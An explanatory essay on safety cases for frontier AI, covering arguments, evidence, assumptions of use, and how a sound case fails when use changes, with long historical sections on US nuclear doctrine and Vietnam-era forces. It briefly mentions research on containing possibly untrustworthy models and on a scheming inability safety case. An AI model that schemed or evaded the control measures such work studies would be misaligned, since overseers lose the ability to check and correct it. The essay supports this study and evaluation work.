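# Safety cases built for one threat and what happens when the use changes

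## What is a safety case, and what does it assume about use?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 AI developers and government researchers have been working out how to write them for AI models. Developers usually write one before a large decision, such as whether to build a system, license it or put it into service. In the usual process, described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The decision-makers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

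The most cited definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reduces this to five questions: what the system is and where people will operate it, what could go wrong, how bad it could be, what can be done about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

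### The parts of the argument

A safety case has one broad claim at the top, for instance that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack once the public can use it. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the writer breaks it into narrower and narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough to test against evidence.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, mainly use two kinds of step to get from a broad claim to narrower ones. In a decomposition, the writer lists the ways attackers could use the model and argues that none of them poses an unacceptable risk, which works only if the list is complete. In a substitution, the writer replaces a claim about the world with a similar claim that a laboratory can test. For example, the writer might argue that a model is poor at finding flaws in real software because it fails a set of hacking exercises.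 This works only if the exercises and the test conditions resemble the real thing. Goemans and colleagues attach both conditions to the argument as "side-claims". The conclusion depends on these assumptions as much as on any test score.

Evidence can be almost anything that bears on a claim, such as test results, expert opinion, development logs or outside audits. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whom the Military Aviation Authority's manual follows closely, holds that an argument without evidence is unfounded and that evidence without an argument is unexplained. People forget the second point. Even with excellent test scores, a safety case still needs an argument for why those tests were the right ones.

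The context (Buhl and colleagues call it the scope) states the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case for an AI model, it covers how the company trained the model, who can access it and how, and which safeguards are running. It also includes an expiry condition. The sketch allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through longer tasks), plus a set amount of further training. Past that point, the developer has to write a new case. An assumption of use is any condition about users, tasks, tools, duration or surroundings that must be true for the safety claim to hold.

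The last part of a safety case is its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked AI safety case with a table of them. One entry is that a comparison with human skill may understate the risk, because a model may use strategies that no human would. Another is about use. The case restricts use of the AI agent by the safety and cybersecurity teams, and someone might break that rule without anyone noticing. This second defeater was still open when the table was published. An open defeater does not invalidate a case by itself, since other parts of the argument may support the conclusion well enough, but listing it lets a reviewer see it and ask about it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for such entries, with a field for the usage conditions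 under which the doubt arises.

### Where the practice comes from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. British workplace safety law at the time mostly prescribed specific fixes. Regulators wrote these rules after accidents, and the rules lagged behind the technology. Under a safety case regime, the regulator instead sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant, has to show how it meets that goal.

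Other industries followed, generally after disasters of their own. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases for offshore installations. The railways adopted the practice after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. Defence adopted it too, and high-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. It is harder to show that safety cases prevent accidents than their spread suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

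The AI field took up safety cases in 2024, when the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) announced that it would sketch them for models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI noted that two developers already had similar plans. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future class of more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind planned safety cases checked by a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, produced jointly by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed that November. In 2025, according to its *Safety Cases* page, AISI added sketches on containing a model that may be untrustworthy, on training by debate, and on safeguards against misuse. Some safety engineers doubt that the AI version has kept enough of the original practice. In *Clear, Compelling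 Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that it concentrates on the moment of release, whereas the older practice runs from first design to decommissioning.

### What AI developers test for

An AI safety case usually starts from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and with what means. Goemans and colleagues build their threat models from an actor, a route to harm and a target. In one, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

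To learn whether a model makes such a scenario feasible, developers run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, usually in an area where that ability could be dangerous. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The thresholds generally appear in a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at each threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. These policies usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and several also cover loss of control over the AI itself.

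These policies began as voluntary commitments, but the law now requires some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document on how its practices match that law and the European Union's code of practice, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

A company's framework applies to every frontier model it makes, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues add that a company cannot make a safety case merely by showing that it followed its framework. It also has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

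Most such explanations have so far been inability arguments, which are safety cases that rest on the claim that the system cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans and colleagues define this strictly to mean that the system is incapable of the harm even with no safeguards. They distinguish it from a control argument, in which existing safeguards prevent the harm, and from a trustworthiness argument, in which the system could do harm but consistently behaves well. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that anyone who cites capability evaluations as evidence that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. The closer a model comes to passing, the less room there is for error in the tests.

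### An invented example: the pathogen test

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model. Its framework contains a biological threshold similar to OpenAI's "High" level, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In the company's threat model, a novice asks the chat model for instructions, follows them, and releases a known pathogen among the public.

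The company recruits biology graduates with no experience of dangerous organisms and divides them into two groups. Each participant plans how to obtain and grow a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Both groups may use the internet, and one may also use the model. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and the two groups score about the same. The safety team reasons that the model gives novices no meaningful help, so it falls below the threshold and releasing it poses no unacceptable risk of a biological catastrophe. Management approves the release.

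Even if the team did all of this well, with enough participants, honest graders and correct statistics, the conclusion depends on five assumptions about use.

1. The user is a human being. The participants were people, so the result concerns what a person with basic training can do with the model's help. It contains no information about what happens when another computer program sends the questions and acts on the answers.

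2. Conversations are short. Each participant had a few afternoons and opened a fresh chat for each question. No exchange ran for weeks or built on a long record of earlier work.

3. The model has no tools. It produced text and a person read it. It could not search the web, run code, keep files or order supplies. OpenAI treats this difference as large enough to write into its next threshold up: one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected tools and equipment, with no human intervention.

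4. The tested safeguards are switched on. The company tested the model as it meant to ship it, trained to refuse certain requests and with a filter on its answers. The result belongs to that combination. On the strict definition the company has not shown inability at all, because it never tried the model with the safeguards off. It has made a control argument and may well be calling it an inability argument.

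5. Harm means mass casualties. The company counted only events with at least 1,000 deaths, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch, which sets the acceptable probability of such an event below one in ten million per year. A model that gave ruinous advice to a thousand customers, one at a time, would have passed the same test with the same score.

A company would probably write down the fourth and fifth of these, since they affect what it promises. The first three are easier to miss because they come from ordinary decisions about the experiment's design, such as whom to recruit and how long to keep them, and don't appear in the top claim. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British Ministry of Defence's online guidance for equipment projects, advises teams to record their assumptions in a separate document and have people with direct knowledge of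 the subject agree them, well before anyone drafts the final report. For AI, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a description of the system, its surroundings and how long the case stays valid.

### A claim about a system in a use

Kelly holds that nobody can argue for safety without considering the context of use. Context matters more in some fields than in others, as aviation shows. Airlines fly in what the Military Aviation Authority describes as a stable and well-understood context, so the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline can argue their parts separately. Military aircraft do many jobs in many places, and the Authority wants one combined argument for each aircraft. When the job changes, a clearly stated context makes it much easier to check whether the old argument still applies. The Ministry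 of Defence's guidance lists a new role, a new operating environment and use beyond the original design intent among the reasons to revise a safety case. Each of these is a change of use, meaning any departure from the assumptions about use after the safety case is made.

General-purpose AI fits this scheme awkwardly because people use a chat model for nearly everything. Buhl and colleagues accept that the stated context will often be widespread, open-ended use. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier models are mostly based on what the model can do, without reference to any particular deployment. This approach has a reasonable basis. If a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, it cannot do so in a hospital, a bank or anywhere else, so how it is used seems irrelevant to the argument.

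The company in the example inferred "cannot" from a narrower observation, that the model did not help certain people on certain tasks under certain conditions. It let those people, tasks and conditions stand in for the real ones, which is reasonable as long as the test resembles actual use. The safety case therefore supports a claim about the model only when a person uses it briefly, without tools and behind its filter, and only about the risk of mass death. If the company later connects the same model, with its parameters unchanged, to a laboratory's ordering system and leaves it running for a month, it no longer has an argument that the model is safe, although it also has no evidence that the model has become dangerous.

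## How can a sound safety case fail when the use changes?

Every claim in a safety case can be correct and most of the danger can still lie outside it, because the conclusion applies only to the uses it covers. A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose people put an AI model to many different uses, and call each one u. Let p(u) be the share of all sessions that go to that use, and let h(u) be its harm rate, the probability that one such session causes harm. The total risk per session is the sum over all uses:

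R = Σ p(u) h(u)

Software engineers have worked with sums like this for decades. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives the version for software that protects a plant. Engineers list every demand the plant might place on the software and how often each occurs, then add up the frequencies of the demands on which the software fails. They call the list with its frequencies an operational profile. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that the same program can look very reliable under one profile and poor under another. Zhao keeps reliability apart from safety, which needs its own analysis of hazards, so applying the formula to harms instead of failures is a simplification, although the addition works the same way.

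A safety case sets an upper limit on h(u) only for the uses it covers, but the sum still includes all other uses.

### An invented calculation

Suppose the safety case covers the uses in 99% of sessions, and one in ten million of those sessions causes harm. The other 1% of sessions involve uses it doesn't cover, and one in ten thousand of those causes harm.

| | Share of sessions | Harm rate | Expected harms per million sessions |
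|---|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | 99% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.099 |
| Uncovered uses | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.000 |
| All uses | 100% | | 1.099 |

The uncovered 1% carries about ten times the risk of everything else. If the company spends a year making the covered uses ten times safer, their contribution falls from 0.099 to about 0.01, which lowers the total from 1.099 to 1.01, or about 8%. Blocking half of the uncovered sessions instead would lower the total by about 45%.

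Zhao retells a similar classic result from ordinary software. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults a team repairs is therefore a poor measure of how many failures it has prevented.

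These numbers depend on the gap between the two harm rates, which here is a factor of a thousand. With shares of 99% and 1%, the uncovered uses add more harm than the covered ones only if they are more than 99 times as harmful per session. If they were ten times as harmful, they would add only about a tenth as much harm as the covered ones, and the company would be right to keep working on the covered uses. But the safety case contains no harm rate for the uncovered uses, so the company cannot tell from it which situation it is in. The only certain limit on that rate is that it cannot exceed one. The case alone therefore guarantees a total risk of no more than about one in a hundred per session, which is a hundred thousand times weaker than the one in ten million on its front page.

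### Five ways to fail

The invented company's pathogen test was a sound experiment, but things can still go wrong for the company in five ways.

Someone may put the model to a use that nobody listed. Suppose a firm that sells synthetic DNA uses the model to flag dangerous orders, and the model passed the pathogen test because it knows little about pathogens. The ignorance that counted as evidence of safety is now a hazard, because the model will fail to flag orders that an expert would stop. A longer list of malicious uses would not have helped, since the firm means well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list even misuse scenarios, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature for systems whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools.

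A use can also stay on the list while its conditions change. For example, the same novice in the threat model still wants the pathogen, but now has six weeks and a version of the model that searches the web and keeps notes in a file from one day to the next. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list further training, scaffolding and the setting of use among the things that change an AI system's risks. Longer tasks also undermine the statistics. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that long or tool-using work breaks this assumption because an early mistake can affect everything after it.

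An increase in the number of users is also a change of conditions, and it is easy to overlook because each session looks the same as before. Suppose the model gives decisive help to one novice in a thousand. A test that gives forty novices access to the model has a 96% chance of including nobody who would get that help. Among 100,000 novices, about a hundred would get it.

Some safeguards respond to only one threat. The company's filter looks for instructions on obtaining and growing pathogens, so it will not flag a user who asks for help breaking into a hospital's computers or making a poison from garden chemicals. The filter is working as its designers intended. But when the logs show no alerts, the company cannot tell whether nobody asked for anything harmful or people asked for harmful things of another kind.

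The company's severity cut-off of 1,000 deaths is another weak point because it leaves out frequent smaller harms. Suppose the model gives fatally wrong advice about medicines once in a million sessions, and the public runs a billion sessions a year. A thousand people would die every year, but no single event would come near the cut-off. Ziosi and colleagues make a related criticism of capability thresholds, which use a model's ability as a stand-in for risk. They argue that such thresholds are poorly suited to harms that ability tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

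There is still a reasonable case for a cut-off. Kaplan and Garrick (*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, 1981) object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor loss as equal when their products match. They prefer to keep the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. The sum R has the same fault if it is treated as a complete measure of risk, and a company may reasonably decide to handle mass death separately and more strictly, but it can't then cite the pathogen test as evidence about medicines.

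Finally, the planned response may be too drastic for a limited case. Suppose the company's only emergency measure is to switch the model off for every customer. Management would do that to stop a pandemic, but probably not to stop one laboratory's month-old automated assistant from ordering odd supplies while two hundred hospitals depend on the same model. The assistant would then keep running. A narrower measure, such as suspending one account or cutting off one tool, would be more useful here.

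### When does the largest case include the smaller ones?

Preparing for the worst threat does not necessarily prepare you for smaller ones, though people often argue that it does. American military planners use the term "lesser included case" for a smaller contingency that they assume is covered by preparation for the largest one. The historian Mark Stout traces the idea to the US Army's field regulations of 1923, which were written with the German army in mind and state that an army fit for a modern war "will prove adequate to any less grave emergency". Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls the idea dangerous because it appeals to common sense but is untrue, since threats differ in kind as well as in size.

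The inference is sometimes valid, so that verdict is a little too sweeping. The inference holds when the smaller harm requires the same steps that the safeguard blocks and the safeguard is usable at the smaller scale. The company's filter meets both conditions for a person who wants to infect one rival with the pathogen in the test. That person has to obtain and grow the organism just as a mass murderer would, and blocking one more answer takes the company almost no extra effort.

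The inference plausibly holds in nuclear deterrence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) proposed that the United States size its nuclear forces to deter Russia and China together, and treat deterring North Korea and Iran as lesser included cases. The force deters by removing an attacker's hope of escaping retaliation. A smaller nuclear attacker needs that same hope, and a threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind remains believable when the attacker is small. A threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable as an answer to a border raid, which was the problem with the American policy of massive retaliation in the 1950s.

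The inference failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated its licensing reviews on large breaks in the pipes that carry a reactor's cooling water, but this accident involved a small leak through a valve that stuck open. The emergency pumps came on automatically, as they should have. But the operators believed that the valve had closed and feared that the system was overfilling, so they cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps running.

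The safeguard for the large break was therefore strong enough for the small one. But the small accident reached the core through a misleading indicator light and two hours of human decisions, which preparation for a burst pipe did nothing to prevent. For a large break, the utility and the regulator had agreed that hydrogen would not build up to a significant level for weeks. The small leak produced enough within ten hours to burn or explode inside the containment building. A government study of 1974 had already found that small breaks of this size were much more likely than large ones and could lead to the same consequences, so in the formula p was higher and h could be just as high.

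The inference from the original use to the new one often holds for one part of a task and fails for another. *Bettering the Balance* (Hosmer, Leed and colleagues, 1997) examined how an American army trained for major war coped with peacekeeping and relief work. Discipline and combat skills carried over, and soldiers who fought in the streets of Kismayu in Somalia needed their ordinary small-unit tactics. Patrolling carried over badly, because combat patrols try to stay hidden while peacekeeping patrols try to be seen. The army's truck tractors did even worse. They were made for paved roads but hauled relief supplies over dirt ones, and at times only one in five was fit to use. An argument from the largest case to a smaller one therefore has to cover each part of the task, since an operation that is smaller overall can still include parts that the original preparation doesn't suit.

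### New proportions and missing categories

A change of use can affect the sum in two different ways, and people often call both "distribution shift". The term properly applies only to the milder one, in which the uses are familiar and only their proportions change, so p(u) changes but h(u) does not. Anyone who has kept a separate harm rate for each use can calculate the new total from the new proportions without running another test.

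Zhao gives an example with error rates instead of harms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The weighted average is about 87% for a user whose questions resemble the first set nine times in ten, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix. The model and its two test scores are the same in both cases. The mixes are illustrations, since nobody measured what real users ask. To make this correction, a company would have to keep the two scores separate instead of publishing only their average.

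An error in the frame is worse, because a whole kind of use is missing from the list. The DNA firm's order desk has no p and no h in the company's calculation, so there is nothing to reweight. Further testing of the listed uses only makes the company surer of a total that leaves something out. Zhao warns that more observations do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile. In an example from Kaplan and Garrick, some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said of course not. Collecting more data on a familiar hazard, such as paper cuts, would not have revealed the snake.

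The two problems also look different to whoever monitors the system. If legal questions grow from a tenth of all sessions to a third, a chart of sessions by category will show it. The order desk's sessions will probably be counted under "biology questions", the nearest category the company has, so the chart will hardly change. Somebody has to read a sample of the sessions in that category to notice the problem before it causes harm.

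Which of the two problems arises depends on what the testers sampled. If a few of the company's test conversations had run for weeks, a later rise in long conversations would only change the proportions, and the company could roughly correct for it. Since none did, it has no harm rate for long conversations. The distinction that testers miss can also be tiny. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, varied by as much as 76 percentage points depending on how the same question was formatted. The experiment does not show how often such formats occur in ordinary use, but hardly anyone would have thought to list them as separate uses.

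### Can any safety case list every use?

Omitting some scenarios does not by itself make a safety case unsound, or a critic could dismiss every safety case. Kaplan and Garrick answered almost exactly this complaint about the 1974 reactor study. The critic argued that real scenarios are infinite in number, that any analysis lists finitely many, and that he was worried about the ones nobody had thought of. They accept his point about risk analysis but reject the conclusion that reactors should therefore not be built. The alternatives have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one choice over another.

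They suggest adding a last line to the list, called "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of, and then asking what probability it deserves. This turns a complaint about missing scenarios into a question about evidence, though they half admit that it looks like a trick. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in "other" has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own line.

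For a new AI model, that evidence is thin. In the invented calculation, the uncovered uses add one harm per million sessions. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the company would need about three million sessions that resemble future use and include no such harm. Someone would also have to be able to notice the harm if it occurred. Statisticians can estimate the share of uses not yet seen, which is p, but the company would still need h.

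A safety case can have limits and still be sound, as long as those limits are stated and monitored. Zhao sketches a claim with stated limits for a customer-service model that answers billing questions and cannot take any action on an account. The claim names the customers, the version of the service and the unit of assessment, which is one conversation about a disputed bill. It requires 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of those conversations (an invented figure), and it lapses after a set period or after certain changes. Because the limits are stated, anyone can see that the old claim no longer applies when a manager later lets the model issue refunds.

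Someone has to check whether customers stay within a stated limit. If the pathogen company writes "no tools" in its safety case but never checks which customers have connected tools, the limit does more to protect the company legally than to protect the public. If it does check, it can block the new use, which lowers p; test the new use, which puts an upper bound on h; or knowingly accept the risk.

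These measures all have drawbacks, which are greatest for general-purpose models. An honest list of limits for the pathogen company would exclude much of what customers want from the model. The company could still release the model to customers who accept the limits, and allow other uses as it tests them. To release it to everyone at once, the company would need some evidence that the uncovered uses are rare or do little harm, which the pathogen test did not provide.

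## What happened when doctrine built for one kind of war met another?

Armed forces spend years preparing for one enemy and often end up fighting another. Between 1953 and 1991 the United States prepared mainly for war with the Soviet Union, which never came. Its forces fought instead in Vietnam, with poor results that historians still argue about, and in the Persian Gulf, where a doctrine written for central Europe worked very well. (A doctrine is a service's agreed account, usually in a manual, of how it intends to fight.)

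### Massive retaliation and small wars

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 promising to end the Korean War and avoid another like it. On 30 October he approved NSC 162/2, a secret paper in which the National Security Council (1953) set out the country's basic defence policy. The Council emphasised the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" on the Soviet Union. It also decided that in any war the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. Money was a large part of the argument, because the government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion and the Council feared that heavy military spending would weaken the economy that paid for defence.

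Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made the case publicly the following January in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954). The country's security efforts were costing over $50 billion a year. He argued that if the enemy could choose the time, place and method of war, the United States had to be ready in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. A threat to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing" would, he said, let it buy one kind of force instead of every kind. He compared this to a town that relies on locks and a good police force instead of an armed guard in every home. He cited Korea as evidence, where he believed the fighting had stopped because the other side feared that the war would spread.

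The logic of threatening nuclear retaliation is sounder than its reputation suggests. In a simple model, a threat deters when the threatened damage, multiplied by the chance that the defender carries it out, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. If an attacker stands to gain a province worth 1 and lose cities worth 1,000, a chance of nuclear retaliation just above one in a thousand should stop him.

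Critics attacked the assumption that an enemy would believe the threat. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in *The Requirements of Deterrence* (1954) that an enemy would doubt a threat if carrying it out would hurt the defender more than losing what was being defended. Once Soviet bombers could reach American cities, a president who answered a border attack with all-out war would be risking those cities for the border. An opponent who saw this might attack anyway, and the president would then have to choose between all-out war and retreat. Robert Osgood, in *Limited War* (1957), and Henry Kissinger, in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), concluded that the United States needed the means to fight limited wars. Kissinger thought at first that it could fight them with small nuclear weapons, a view he later largely gave up. General Maxwell Taylor, who had just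 retired as Army chief of staff, called his alternative "flexible response" in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960).

The Council had anticipated the objection in NSC 162/2, where it warned that growing Soviet nuclear power might weaken the American deterrent against local attacks, and that the threat of general war would become harder to use as such a war became more destructive. It also asked for American and allied forces that could move quickly against local aggression. The written policy was therefore broader than the name "massive retaliation" suggested, and officials fell back on the broader version almost at once. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique from March 1954, describes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and his colleagues explaining the doctrine away, while Eisenhower denied that it was new.

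It is hard to judge whether the policy worked. Less than four months after Dulles spoke, Vietnamese communist forces captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not intervene. This resembles the failure Kaufmann predicted, although Dulles's warning about Indochina had covered open aggression by the Chinese army, which did not occur, and he had conceded in the speech that there would be local setbacks. The policy was also meant to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. None came, but nobody can show that one would have come without the policy. Dulles's own evidence is open to the same doubt, because Stalin's death in March 1953 is another plausible reason the Korean War ended.

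### An army for the atomic battlefield

Massive retaliation left the US Army with little to do. Its leaders criticised the policy while rebuilding the Army for nuclear war. Andrew Bacevich tells this story in *The Pentomic Era* (1986), using records and journals of the period.

The Army assumed that a single nuclear weapon could destroy a regiment, so it divided each division into five "battle groups", big enough to fight alone and small enough for a commander to accept losing one. Each battle group had five companies, hence the name "Pentomic". The airborne version shrank from just over 17,000 soldiers to 11,486, gave up its tanks and heavier guns, and relied on a nuclear rocket called Honest John. In an attack, nuclear weapons would blow a gap in the enemy's line and soldiers would drive through it in column. In defence, the battle groups would hold separate positions, with three to five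 miles between their centres by one estimate. They had no good way to watch the gaps or to bring in supplies once the enemy had got behind them.

The Army tested the method of attack in the Nevada desert in 1955, in an exercise called Desert Rock VI. An armoured force waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion and was advancing eight minutes after the blast. Reporters were impressed, but the Army's own classified report called it "an unrealistic maneuver". Officers had postponed the test three times to get the right weather and had spent days positioning each vehicle. For the half hour before the explosion, the crews sat with their engines and radios off, unable to see or shoot. More than a hundred wheeled vehicles, which the force needed for fuel, repairs and medical evacuation, took no part. The commander had hoped to drive straight across ground zero, but radiation inside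 the leading tanks forced him to turn away about 900 metres short of it.

After a later test in the series, the Army reported that the planners had put demonstrating "the Army at its best" ahead of evaluation. This partly explains why the exercises did not stop the reorganisation.

Army leaders said the new Pentomic divisions could fight with or without nuclear weapons, but in the 1957 fiscal year more than 43% of the Army's research and development spending went to missiles and nuclear weapons, against 4.5% for new vehicles and 4.3% for artillery. Commanders found the divisions almost unusable for ordinary fighting. With no level of command between the division and the battle group, one general might have to direct as many as 16 units. The divisions could not supply themselves in continuous operations, so commanders took soldiers from combat units to fill the gap. Senior officers held back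 their criticism while the designers were still serving, but years later General Paul Freeman called the Pentomic division "a mess".

Bacevich concludes that the reforms of the 1950s made the Army less effective in Vietnam. Part of that claim is easy to accept, because missiles took money and talented people away from other work, and a veteran of Korea would have recognised most of the Army's equipment in 1961, apart from missiles and some aircraft. But no Pentomic division fought in Vietnam. RAND's *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century* dates the Pentomic era to 1956–1960, and the Army had changed to another structure before its large units arrived in 1965. Bacevich himself writes that the Army dropped the whole scheme "with almost unseemly haste" after Kennedy became president. Any harm the reforms did in Vietnam must have come from what the Army had neglected to buy and the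 habits its officers had formed, which are harder to trace than changes in how divisions were organised.

Some Army officers saw the problem at the time but disagreed about the remedy. In 1959 Colonel Francis Bradley wrote that a war with the Soviet Union could only be nuclear and that the Army should stop pretending otherwise. Colonel Arthur Collins replied that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited. Both thought it impossible to prepare one army for both nuclear and conventional war. Colonel William DePuy disagreed, because the Soviet Union presented both threats and an army prepared for only one would leave the other unanswered. He wanted larger forces of both kinds, which required the additional spending that the Eisenhower administration had set out to avoid.

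### One war plan for Berlin

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union threatened the Western position in Berlin, and Kennedy had to ask what his nuclear forces could do in a crisis that might begin with a dispute over access to one city. The plan for using them was SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which took effect that April. It combined the nuclear forces of all the services in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a Joint Chiefs estimate from June that a full attack would kill about half the Soviet population.

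*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for Kennedy on 13 September, offered 14 options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. The attack would grow from 1,004 aircraft and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons, with almost no warning, to 2,244 carrying 3,267, with 14 hours or more. None of the options was a small attack for a small war. The president could hold back strikes on some countries or types of target, including cities, but the Chiefs warned of "grave risks" if he did and told him the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

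The Chiefs had serious reasons to think that extra options could make the response less reliable in the war they had in mind. Later waves of bombers depended on earlier waves to destroy air defences, so cancelling some strikes endangered the rest. Most of the weapons might not survive on the ground if the president held them back for later use. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, but many of these were near cities, and fallout would kill millions whatever the attackers intended. The Soviet government might therefore be unable to tell a limited attack from a total one. The Chiefs also wanted a plan simple enough to carry out after a surprise attack had wrecked communications and headquarters.

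That defence does not help much with Berlin, where the war might have started differently. Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, had already written an alternative, which an Air Force officer, William Y. Smith, summarised in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Kaysen proposed a small, surprise nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union's few long-range missiles and other forces that could reach the United States. He hoped that sparing Soviet cities would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones, but he recognised that the plan was risky.

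In *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, William Burr (2001) describes how Kennedy's military adviser sent the Joint Chiefs questions on 19 September, including whether the forces could leave out China or Eastern Europe. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman, replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was far better than anything before it and that the next plan would be more flexible. Burr concludes that, for the moment, Kennedy had no military alternative to the massive attack. On 17 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his deadline on Berlin. The crisis showed that Kennedy had too few military options, but it never tested the plan, and a defender of massive retaliation could count it as a success.

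The next version, SIOP-63, had more options, but *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports that one insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation". In January 1974 President Nixon signed NSDM-242, a directive that ordered planning for limited nuclear attacks meant to stop a war before it became total. Burr finds that the structure of the attack options did not change fundamentally until the late 1970s, well over a decade after flexible response became official policy. Replacing the strategy took less time than replacing the target lists, the weapons and the procedures that officers had built around the old one.

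### Fighters over North Vietnam

The Air Force brought much of the same preparation to the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, which began in 1965. Its main strike aircraft was the F-105, which Republic Aviation had designed to fly fast and low into defended territory with a nuclear bomb in an internal bay. Over North Vietnam the crews usually put a fuel tank in the bay and hung ordinary bombs outside. They had to return to the same defended bridges and railway yards again and again, because ordinary bombs could not do what one nuclear bomb would have done in a single flight. Republic built 833 F-105s, and the Air Force lost more than 300 of them to enemy action.

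These losses do not prove that the design was at fault. The F-105 flew many of the most dangerous missions of the war, often along predictable routes and under political limits on what its pilots could attack. Another aircraft on the same missions might have done no better.

The evidence on air combat is clearer. The Navy had ordered the F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter of the Vietnam War, to protect its ships from bombers. Early versions had no built-in gun and relied on guided missiles. The longest-ranged of these, the Sparrow, worked best against a large, distant target flying steadily. The North Vietnamese sent small fighters that turned hard at close range. American pilots usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, which took away the Sparrow's main advantage, its range. Few of them had practised close combat against an aircraft unlike their own.

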